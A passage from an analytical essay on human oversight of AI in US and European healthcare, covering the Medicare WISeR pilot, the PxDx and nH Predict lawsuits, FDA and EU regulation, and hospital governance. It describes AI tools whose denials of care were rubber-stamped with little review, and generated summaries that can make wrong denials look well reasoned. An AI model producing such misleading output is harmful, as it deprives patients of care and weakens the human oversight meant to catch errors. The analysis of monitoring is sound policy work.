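5. The vendor sends its decision, normally within three days, with a detailed explanation of any denial. The doctor can resubmit as often as she likes and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise.

A doctor who still disagrees can treat the patient and submit a claim, which the contractor will deny. The doctor or the patient can use Medicare's formal appeals only after that denial. The woman with back pain would therefore have the injection before knowing who will pay for it.

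The guide's list of what a denial letter must contain doesn't include the clinician's name, so a doctor in Texas may learn less about who refused her request than a doctor dealing with a California insurer. For claims reviewed after treatment, the vendor must send the contractor a log of its medical review. CMS also collects figures on approvals, denials, response times and reversals. A count of how often clinicians overruled the software would be more useful for judging human review, but the examples CMS gave vendors don't include one.

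The payment design is the most contentious part. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes a calculation that comes to this:

Payment = average Medicare spending on the service × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment

The discount removes savings that Medicare's contractors would probably have made anyway. Suppose a service costs Medicare $1,000, the discount is 3% and the vendor's rate is 20%, a figure that a consultant suggested in Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. The vendor earns $194 if it denies the service and the denial stands, and nothing if it approves the service. CMS lowers the payment for inaccurate or late decisions, but records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that is suing CMS for them, show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. After a 10%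 reduction, the vendor in this example would still make about $175.

CMS also has payment rules that serve as safeguards. It pays the vendor once per patient and service, however many times the doctor resubmits, and the vendor bears the cost of each review. CMS also withholds or recovers the payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. These rules should discourage denials that doctors will contest. They do much less to prevent wrong denials that nobody contests, which are also the ones a human reviewer most needs to catch.

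Some evidence suggests that human review changes decisions. In Texas, the vendor Cohere Health approved 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. That would mean 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first were approved later, although missing paperwork may have arrived in between. Humata Health, the Oklahoma vendor, told Think Global Health that it approves 88% of requests immediately and sends the rest to a physician and nurse, who approve many of them.

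Sources disagree about who makes the final decision. An anonymous engineer at one vendor told Think Global Health that CMS employees do. But in a 2026 decision, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes contractors paying or denying claims according to the vendor's decision. CMS documents support GAO's account.

Use of the targeted services fell quickly. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study comparing the pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, though the gap narrowed after the first three months. In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*,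 Levin-Scherz (2026) notes that the counts included patients outside Medicare, which may hide a larger effect on Medicare patients. The study doesn't show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, so it can't establish whether WISeR is working.

Two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more than it approved. One request was pending for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters from CMS to four of the six vendors. CMS told Virtix that Virtix had sent blank or incomplete decision letters, and found that Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review. That may be true, but a doctor who receives a blank letter can't tell whether a clinician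 read the patient's file.

In Ohio, by contrast, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Because only human reviewers could deny coverage, automatic approval was the only lawful shortcut, and it cost Medicare money rather than depriving patients of treatment.

In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The pilot is still running in early December, under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11.

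### Two tests of the human decision

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's PxDx software compared the diagnosis on a bill with the test or treatment and flagged pairs that Cigna's rules didn't accept. Cigna's doctors signed off on every denial, but they did so in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

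At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors 100 hours, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes each. Cigna objected that PxDx was simple code-matching that sped up payment, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. That's a fair point about harm, although some patients were left with bills. It doesn't address the lack of individual review, because nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a class action proceed, partly because the patients' plans had promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity.

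The dispute over nH Predict is harder to judge. The tool, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compared a patient with past patients to predict how long she would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation facility. Families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the predictions to cut off care for Medicare Advantage patients against their doctors' advice. The news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool only guided care planning and that medical directors made coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

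In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had written in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, and had not mentioned AI. The judge didn't decide whether the algorithm had replaced them.

In both cases, patients got past the first stage of the lawsuit partly because the insurer had promised them a human decision. A time log is enough to make PxDx look bad, but the naviHealth case needs different evidence. A reviewer there could have spent an hour on a file and still had a target to meet, so the court would need to see the instructions to staff and how often anyone departed from the prediction.

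### What changes with generative AI

PxDx applied fixed rules to billing codes and nH Predict made a statistical prediction, so neither tool was generative. Insurers are now adding language models that read hundreds of pages of records, pick out the passages relevant to the coverage criteria, and draft a summary or decision letter for the reviewer. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that its Claude models could check a prior authorization request against coverage rules and propose a decision for the insurer's review.

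It's hard to tell how far generative AI has spread in coverage review. In a 2025 survey cited by CMS, 92% of health insurers in 16 states used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it, but that figure covers both old and new kinds of software. EFF says little is known about the systems WISeR vendors use, and an engineer who spoke to Think Global Health said they perform much like the text-analysis software insurers have had for decades.

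A generated summary could make a careless review harder to detect. PxDx gave its doctors a mismatched pair of codes with no argument, whereas a language model can give a reviewer three fluent paragraphs explaining why the woman with back pain doesn't qualify. If her failed physical therapy appears only in a scanned letter that the model missed, the summary will be wrong but the denial will look well reasoned. The reviewer may also be inclined to agree with the summary because of automation bias. SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history but doesn't say whether reading a summary of it is enough, so insurers have good reason to assume it is unless regulators say otherwise.

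### What appeals can show

Critics often cite successful appeals as proof that insurers' reviews are poor. Among the large insurers KFF examined for 2025, appeals overturned 67% of contested denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. KFF's earlier analysis, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, put the Medicare Advantage figure at 80.7%, including denials overturned only in part.

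But few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests, patients appeal 1,000 of them, and 670 appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 67%, but the insurer has reversed only 6.7% of its denials, and nobody has looked again at the other 9,000. The true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly all. The same problem applies to the nH Predict lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs allege a 90% error rate based on reversed appeals, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

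A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have left out the physical therapy notes and sent them with the appeal, in which case both decisions were right given the records available. A low reversal rate isn't reassuring either, because the people who hear appeals may be as careless as the people who denied the requests. KFF reports that Medicare Advantage sends every denial a plan upholds on appeal to an independent reviewer, which may push plans to look harder at the first appeal. That could be why their reversal rate is the highest. Since nobody appeals an approval, reversal rates can't show how often software approves care that it shouldn't.

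A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of how often denials are wrong than appeals do. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 prior authorization denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Its reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the reversal rates on appeal, but insurers deny millions of requests a year, so it still affects a great many patients. CMS says it will regularly audit WISeR vendors' decisions against the same kind of criteria, so it could publish comparable figures for each vendor's denials and approvals.

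## The case for holding the manufacturer responsible

Rules that require a doctor's signature, or a human reviewer for coverage denials, rely on a conscientious person being able to find the software's mistakes. Some doctors think this is unsafe, and that the company that built the software should have to find more of the mistakes before anyone uses it.

Toro-Tobon (2026) makes the case most directly in *Clinician in the loop*, an article in The BMJ. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. This approach comes from engineering and is meant to keep patients safe while letting hospitals adopt AI quickly. But it works only if clinicians who are already short of time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems whose workings they can't see. Toro-Tobon calls this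 "a fragile assumption" and argues that the approach moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who become the "final guarantors" of products they didn't design.

This complaint is partly about fairness, but its stronger argument is about who can prevent errors. Lawyers and economists often assign responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". For many AI errors, that is the developer. An automatic dose check would have caught the furosemide error. The developer could write it once, and it would protect patients at every hospital that uses the tool. Without it, every doctor has to compare the doses by hand. If clinicians spent one extra minute checking each encounter that Microsoft's scribe handles in a quarter, the checking would take about 500,000 hours.

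The same test sometimes makes the doctor responsible. If a patient mentions in the corridor that she has stopped taking a drug, the developer can't engineer the system to include that in the draft. The most defensible version of this view therefore makes the developer responsible for errors that reviewers can't reasonably be expected to find, and the clinician responsible for the rest.

Provider groups took a similar argument to the FDA in October 2026. They want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. In response to an earlier FDA request, hospitals and medical groups had already said that somebody should monitor AI devices after sale and that this was the manufacturers'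 job, according to MedTech Dive. The AMA (the American Medical Association) has called for "risk-based oversight" by the FDA. It has also published a framework for dividing responsibility when clinical AI fails, which Muoio (2026) covers in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

### What the FDA is considering

The October comments responded to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on August 18, 2026. It is neither guidance nor a rule. The FDA states that the paper proposes no change in policy and sets no expectations for the evidence companies must submit. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative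 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and key guidance followed years later.

The FDA's starting point is a chart with two axes. One axis is how much the software does, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, divides into four levels:

1. It gives information without pointing to any action, such as a score for someone's risk of heart disease.
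2. It directs somebody to act, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts on its own.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if somebody relied on it. Lenz compares the chart to the international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As supervision decreases, an error becomes more likely to reach the patient.

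Two examples show why the FDA wants both axes. A chatbot that tells a patient with diabetes how to adjust her long-acting insulin is only at the second level of the activity axis, because she decides whether to inject the dose, but a large overdose could kill her. A program that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor is at the top of that axis, but a mistake would usually do less damage. Both examples are the FDA's, as reported in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved. Innolitics says the FDA puts the strep program below one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke on its own, and puts advice on insulin high on the chart even though it's "just information".

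The FDA would look at the substance of an output rather than its wording. According to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if the software avoids words such as "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't necessarily make it less so. A conversation can also start with general information and drift into instructions. Looking at substance is sensible because otherwise a company could lower its product's risk rating just by adding a disclaimer.

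The FDA also asks whether the user can judge the output. It is considering whether a tool is riskier when used by a patient than by a doctor, or by a generalist than by a specialist. Even a measurement that recommends nothing can be risky if the user cannot check it independently. The agency would in effect treat the reviewer's knowledge as part of the product's safety, which is close to the idea behind the exemption for clinical decision support.

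### Testing the product before sale

The FDA's proposed evaluation borrows from medical training. Medical schools and licensing boards test a doctor's knowledge and skills, then watch her work under supervision, rather than testing her on every case she might meet. For generative AI, the equivalents would be benchmarking and clinical confirmation.

Benchmarking means running the product through a large set of standard tests outside patient care. The company would have to test the finished product, including its prompts, safety filters and screen design, because a good score for the underlying language model is little evidence of how a device built on it will perform. Innolitics lists ten areas of testing, covering safety, clinical skill, consistency across patients and settings, and, for some products, the ability to carry out multi-step tasks. Several bear directly on human review. False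 confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure, and testers would check whether the device's way of communicating encourages automation bias. Sending every patient to the emergency department would also count against a product, so a company couldn't pass by making it excessively cautious.

Clinical confirmation would then check the product under realistic conditions. The FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigor:

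1. The company runs the product on past patients' data.
2. The product works alongside real care, but nobody treating the patient sees its outputs ("shadow deployment").
3. Actors play patients in standard scenarios.
4. Clinicians judge the product's performance on real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, which follows new patients and may be a randomized trial.

Not every product would need the last of these. The benchmark for the company's results is also undecided. Options include the consensus of a panel of clinicians, the performance of a typical clinician, and the care a patient would have received without the device. The third is easy to meet when the patient would otherwise have received no care, but it may be the most relevant to that patient.

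WSGR, another law firm, notes that for some products the FDA may want to evaluate the human and the AI together. In the g-AMIE study, physicians' edits made the AI's diagnoses worse more often than better, so testing the AI alone would have misrepresented what patients would receive. A company that relies on doctors to catch errors should have to show how many they catch when using its screen with a normal workload. Shadow deployment can't measure this, because the people who would review the outputs don't see them.

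Premarket testing is also poor at finding rare errors. If a tool makes no dangerous mistakes in 300 test cases, the test shows with 95% confidence only that its true rate of such mistakes is below about 1%. The rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of error-free cases. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free cases, and a tool with that rate would still make 3,000 dangerous mistakes in 30 million encounters. The FDA acknowledges that the question of sample size is unresolved and asks for advice.

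Automated grading could make large tests practical. The FDA's draft principles include the possibility of using a language model as a grader, which would have to meet the same demands for independence as a human expert. Innolitics goes further, suggesting that experts might label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and train a model on them to judge the rest. This would save much expert time, but the grader may miss the same kinds of error as the product, so people would still need to check a sample of its decisions.

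### Monitoring it afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their products more afterwards. A company might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after each significant change, check for declining performance, or have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs. The agency asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and how anyone would evaluate those systems.

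Innolitics favors relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after release. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product in one group of patients, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also says that premarket costs can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a financial interest because it sells the engineering work that monitoring requires, but small premarket studies do have limits. Lenz is more skeptical that the change will happen. The FDA's device center has suggested before that later data could fill gaps in premarket evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on it. She also thinks that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

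Another problem with the trade is that the clinicians using the product will, in practice, have to deal with its errors while the company collects its data. Approving a less certain product would therefore make the FDA rely more on the people Toro-Tobon thinks are overloaded. The trade makes more sense for products whose errors do little harm and are easy to correct than for products that give advice about insulin.

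Many device makers also don't control the model inside their product. They rent a general-purpose model (a foundation model) from a company such as OpenAI or Google, which may update it for reasons unrelated to medicine. The FDA already lets companies get certain changes approved in advance, but Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI may be difficult to specify beforehand. The device maker could rerun its tests after each update, but only if it knows about the update.

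The FDA suggests voluntary "master files", in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information about its model, such as where the training data came from, how the model tends to fail in healthcare, and how the developer will announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. Having a file wouldn't mean the FDA had approved the model for medical use, and the device maker would remain responsible for showing that its product works. Because the files would be voluntary, a model developer with plenty of other customers may not submit one. The FDA itself recognizes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

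The FDA's last set of questions is about agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software. An agent might read a blood test, change a dose, send the prescription and message the patient. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether fewer opportunities for human review call for additional oversight. One of its proposed tests is whether an agent stops for a person's approval before doing something irreversible. That would place review where it is most useful, although the developer would have to decide which steps count as irreversible. Messaging a patient could count, because a frightening message can't be unsent. The AMA's own framework for agents would require evidence before they are given clinical authority, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA*.

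### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

Clinicians' groups want less of the safety case to depend on clinicians. If the manufacturer must prove that the product is safe, a doctor's review becomes an additional safeguard rather than the main one. Doctors can still want the final say over an output without wanting the blame for every error in it.

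Manufacturers have mostly asked the FDA to work with its existing rules. In response to the earlier request on monitoring, their trade groups said existing controls were sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. One group, MDMA, distinguished "locked" models, which don't change on their own and might need no monitoring after sale, from models that keep learning, which might need special controls. That distinction is less helpful for generative AI, because a locked model can still fail when a hospital uses it on a new kind of patient or a longer record. Another group, AdvaMed, argued in January 2025 that new powers over generative AI were unnecessary until someone had found a gap in the current ones, according to RAPS. This position would leave each company to decide how much it relies on a human reviewer and to defend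 that choice when it applies for approval.

The technology industry takes a similar position but concedes more. In a letter written before the discussion paper, CTA, which represents consumer technology companies, acknowledged that healthcare has "few established protocols" for deciding who should monitor generative AI after hospitals install it. CTA wanted flexible guidance without burdensome mandates.

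*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) notes that patients also sent comments. They are most affected by the question of what the FDA should do about tools with no clinician involved. A doctor given a bad insulin recommendation has training and a medical record to check it against. A patient using the same tool at home may have neither, so the manufacturer's testing could be the only check.

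The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, doesn't want the FDA to presume that a tool is riskier because patients use it. In its October 19 letter, the Chamber contrasts a tool that prepares information for a later appointment with one that recommends changing a drug immediately. It wants the risk rating to reflect every step between the output and the treatment, "including the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer". It also asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and for tests of specific tasks rather than general "competency", a term it thinks could imply humanlike ability. It worries that a chart with sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around those boundaries instead of the risks.

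Most of this is reasonable, and a tool with a qualified reviewer probably is safer than the same tool without one. But Toro-Tobon objects to giving a manufacturer credit for having a reviewer. Suppose a tool is wrong in 4% of cases and the company assumes that doctors will catch 90% of the errors. Errors would then remain in 0.4% of cases. If busy doctors catch only half, errors would remain in 2% of cases, five times as many, although the product and the reviewers' qualifications are the same. The FDA could resolve the disagreement by giving credit only for the share of errors that reviewers catch in realistic tests. That would give the Chamber's members a reason to design better review screens and give doctors some protection against having to make up for bad ones.

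### The EU's design requirement

The EU has gone further than the FDA by writing human oversight into its requirements for manufacturers. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, which covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The company must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can:

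- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its outputs correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The manufacturer must build oversight measures into the product where that is technically feasible, and tell the hospital about any others the hospital needs to put in place. Writing "a clinician must review all outputs" in the manual is not enough. If the screen hides the source of a recommendation or makes it hard to refuse, the product itself may break the law. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

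However, Article 14 is about what a person is able to do, so the manufacturer will still have complied if a doctor never presses a working override button. Some of the powers are also narrower than they sound. A doctor can reverse a dose on a screen, but not a discharge summary that the family doctor has already acted on. A button that stops the software for one patient doesn't necessarily stop it for the rest of the hospital.

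None of this applies to medical devices yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2027, but amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 moved the date to August 2, 2028. High-risk systems that aren't part of a regulated product, such as software for prioritizing emergency calls, have an earlier date of December 2, 2027. Devices already on the market by the deadline are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A revision of the medical device rules that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would also move devices to a part of the Act whose requirements don't apply to them directly. If lawmakers accept that change, Article 14 would affect devices only through later rules made under device law.

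### Where a manufacturer's responsibility runs out

Medical device law doesn't cover many of the tools clinicians use most. The FDA doesn't typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), and Hall Render lists clinical documentation and patient outreach among the uses that may fall outside the FDA's authority. Generative AI in primary care is also often general-purpose and unregulated, according to Toro-Tobon. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that even developers can find it hard to tell whether their software is a device, and Covington criticizes the discussion paper for not helping them.

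The furosemide error could put a patient back in hospital, but it probably wouldn't appear on the FDA's chart at all, because the tool that made it only drafts documents. The same wrong dose from a tool that recommends treatment could be near the severe end of the chart, even though the harm to the patient would be the same.

Very few generative AI products have been through the FDA's process. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees and cites UpDoc, a language-model product that the FDA cleared in December 2025 for a narrow use under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a fixed protocol with a conversational exterior. Either way, the kind of premarket evidence the FDA describes doesn't exist for most of the outputs that clinicians now review.

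Supporters of this view can reply that device law isn't the only way to hold a company responsible. Before signing a contract for an AI scribe, a hospital can demand test results, notice of updates and the right to audit the product, as Hall Render recommends. Large health systems have the bargaining power to get these terms, but a two-doctor practice doesn't. Ordinary product liability may do more than contracts. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product whether or not it is a medical device. An injured patient won't have to prove that the developer was careless, but will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury.

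Another difficulty is that a product's performance depends partly on the hospital using it. One hospital may connect a summary tool to its full prescription history, while another gives it only the doctors' notes. Accents, medical specialties and local abbreviations also vary. A manufacturer can test a range of settings but not all of them, and it may not learn that a hospital has changed its records until the errors start. At an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI in 2024, some panel members thought responsibility might belong with the health systems that deploy the products. RAPS reported that Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, argued that local governance was probably more important than national governance.

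This is a good reason to share responsibility, but not to excuse the manufacturer. A company can specify which records its product needs, design the product not to run without them, and provide a test that each hospital can repeat on its own patients. It can also compare results across customers, which no hospital can do alone. If twenty hospitals report outdated doses, the manufacturer is the first to know that the fault isn't local. But if a clinician corrects 80 mg to 40 mg without reporting it, the manufacturer learns of the error only if the software records the correction and the hospital agrees to share it.

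The manufacturer also can't see the patient, so it doesn't know that this woman's kidneys were strained on day five or that she has trouble getting to the pharmacy. It can't stop an individual summary unless it has built an automatic check that recognizes the problem. It can change or withdraw the product, but usually too late to help the patient whose summary revealed the fault.

The natural answer to this is Pan and colleagues' division of accountability, which leaves judgment about the individual case to the physician. A company can be responsible for how often its drafts contain outdated doses and whether the screen makes them easy to spot, while the doctor is responsible for decisions that depend on knowing the patient. This division is harder to apply after an injury, when the company says the doctor should have checked the prescription and the doctor says the software should have.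 The best evidence for settling that dispute would be a premarket study of how often competent doctors miss the same error on the same screen. If most of them miss it, blaming the doctor who signed won't prevent the error from harming another patient.

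## The case for control by the hospital

The hospital is better placed than the doctor or the manufacturer to deal with a recurring error. A doctor who corrects a wrong dose protects one patient, and the manufacturer may not hear about the error for months. The hospital chose the tool, decides which records the tool can read, and can stop everyone there from using it. People who favor hospital control argue that whoever can find a recurring error should also be able to stop it.

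Suppose a tool puts an outdated dose in 1 of every 500 discharge summaries. A doctor who signs ten summaries a week will see the error about once a year and will probably take it for a one-off. A hospital that issues 1,000 summaries a week will have about two such errors a week, so anyone who reads all the doctors' reports of them could spot the pattern within a month or so. But this works only if doctors report what they correct and somebody has the job of reading the reports.

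The hospital also sets the reviewers' workload. If managers buy an AI scribe and then add two patients to every clinic, doctors lose the time they would have spent checking its notes. The manufacturer can't prevent that, and an individual doctor usually can't either.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a nonprofit that works on patient safety, regards hospital control as necessary. Its *AI Governance* describes a "flipped responsibility" in which the health system has to validate AI because vendors and regulators don't. IHI wants health systems to set up internal reporting of harm, decide in advance who hears about a problem, and keep reassessing tools after buying them. This oversight would include software for documentation and claims, which the FDA mostly doesn't regulate.

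### What the Joint Commission asks of hospitals

The Joint Commission is a private organization that accredits American hospitals. In June 2025, Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies. Their guidance, Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, followed in September. It has seven elements:

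1. **Policies and governance.** The hospital has a formal structure for overseeing AI, led by at least one designated person with technical expertise. Its board gets regular updates on how staff use AI and what results.
2. **Privacy and transparency.** The hospital protects patients' data, tells patients when AI directly affects their care, and gets their consent where relevant.
3. **Data security.** It encrypts data, restricts access, and limits by contract what vendors may do with the data.
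4. **Quality monitoring.** It asks vendors how they tested a tool, then keeps testing the tool itself after installation.
5. **Voluntary, blinded reporting.** It reports AI safety events confidentially to an independent organization, which can share the lessons without identifying the hospital.
6. **Risk and bias assessment.** It checks whether a tool suits its own patients. A tool developed on young, healthy people may do worse with older ones.
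7. **Education and training.** Staff learn how to use each tool and what its limits are.

The fourth and fifth elements matter most for the argument about patterns. A hospital is supposed to compare outputs with known answers, watch for changes after updates, and report recurring errors to its leaders and the vendor. Its existing quality and patient safety teams can do this. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with documentation. That is a sensible way to ration effort, but the tool that wrote the furosemide summary would count as a documentation tool and be checked less often.

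Voluntary reporting also has a weakness, because a hospital can choose not to report and the independent organization won't know what went unreported. The Joint Commission and CHAI chose voluntary reporting partly to avoid a regulatory burden that could hold back innovation, and hospitals may well report more candidly when nobody will publish their names.

Both the guidance and the certification based on it are voluntary. Joint Commission (2026) launched the certification on June 1, 2026, and a hospital doesn't need Joint Commission accreditation to apply, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. They apply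 to the organization and don't validate individual products. A patient at a certified hospital can therefore infer that it has a process for monitoring its scribe, but not that the scribe is accurate.

Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, was the first to earn the certification, according to its announcement *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026). The summary at the top of the announcement is labeled "AI generated", a label that many clinical notes lack.

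Shortly before the launch, CHAI (2026) published eight "playbooks" to help hospitals put the guidance into practice and prepare for certification. More than 100 healthcare organizations contributed. *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for small health centers, explains CHAI's risk-rating method, which includes human review as a factor. An AI tool rates as low risk on that factor if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, medium if review is optional, and high if nobody reviews it first.

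Toro-Tobon's objection to giving manufacturers credit for a reviewer applies here too, but a hospital can measure how long its own doctors take to review an output and how many errors they miss. The low rating could depend on those figures.

### Who can switch a tool off

The Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance calls for a designated leader, a team and an informed board, but it doesn't specify who can suspend a tool. CHAI's slides come closer by advising health centers to "define escalation and override paths" and to set criteria for decommissioning a tool, but each center still has to decide who has the final say.

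Hospital leaders recognize the problem. *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the American Hospital Association's summary of a panel discussion, states that "Governance that can't say no isn't governance." The association recommends an oversight group with real authority that meets often enough to keep up with the technology. But even a committee that meets every week can't immediately stop a tool that starts producing dangerous summaries between meetings.

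The federal government's SAFER guides are checklists that hospitals use to assess the safety of their electronic health records. *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), a SAFER guide from ONC (the older name for ASTP), says organizations must give "anyone in the organization's information technology department" clear written instructions and authority to turn off an AI system at any hour if there is a problem.

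That broad power belongs to the people who can physically use it, not to the clinicians who find the errors. A technician on the night shift can tell that a system has crashed but probably can't tell that 80 mg should be 40 mg, so the doctor who notices has to call the help desk and convince the staff there. ONC leaves each hospital to define a "problem" and decide who may turn the tool back on.

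Elsewhere in the guide, ONC suggests naming a few senior people, such as the chief nursing officer or head of pharmacy, who can approve urgent safety changes to the health record. Combining the two ideas would work better than either alone. A technician could stop the tool immediately, and a named clinician could decide within hours whether it stays off.

ONC also wants a plan for working without the AI, like the plans hospitals have for when their records system fails. If a hospital has cut its clerical staff because software drafts the discharge summaries, suspending that software could delay patients going home. Its leaders would then have a strong reason not to suspend it, even though they have the power to.

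The rest of the AI checklist is demanding. Among other things, ONC recommends that:

- an oversight committee with AI experts keeps an inventory of every clinical AI system, including its version and the person responsible for it
- the hospital tests each system on local data before routine use and periodically afterwards
- a person who takes responsibility for an AI recommendation approves it before it goes to a patient
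- clinicians sign a form acknowledging the risks before they get access
- the hospital keeps and regularly reviews a log of AI use.

ONC describes the guides as informational and says they are not for legal compliance, even though some of these items use the word "must". The form lets a hospital rate each practice from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". ONC calls the evidence for the AI practice "medium". The guide was last revised in August 2024, before many of the tools now in use existed.

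### England's clinical safety officer

England gives hospital control a more formal basis through two national standards for the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organization that deploys the product. Each of them appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient, and a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough to use.

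For the furosemide tool, an entry in the hazard log might read like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The summary lists a dose that the team has since changed |
| Cause | The model uses an early note and misses a later one |
| Possible harm | Dehydration, kidney injury, readmission |
| Existing control | The discharging doctor reviews the draft |
| Additional control | Software compares each dose with the current prescription |
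| Remaining risk | The clinical safety officer's estimate after both controls |

The last row requires the officer to estimate how much a doctor's review reduces the risk, which a policy of "a clinician reviews all outputs" does not require. If there is no evidence that doctors catch outdated doses, the officer can insist on the automatic check before the tool goes live. But the estimate is only as reliable as its evidence, because an officer who wants the project to go ahead can write down an optimistic guess.

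NHS England, the national body that oversees the health service, applies this system to ambient scribes. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reports that the April 2025 guidance tells organizations to assign a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks and complete the DCB0160 documents. According to SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent general practitioners, NHS England said in June 2025 that providers must finish the safety assessment before deployment and must not use products that fall short of NHS standards. The deploying organization or the individual clinician would be liable for using such a product.

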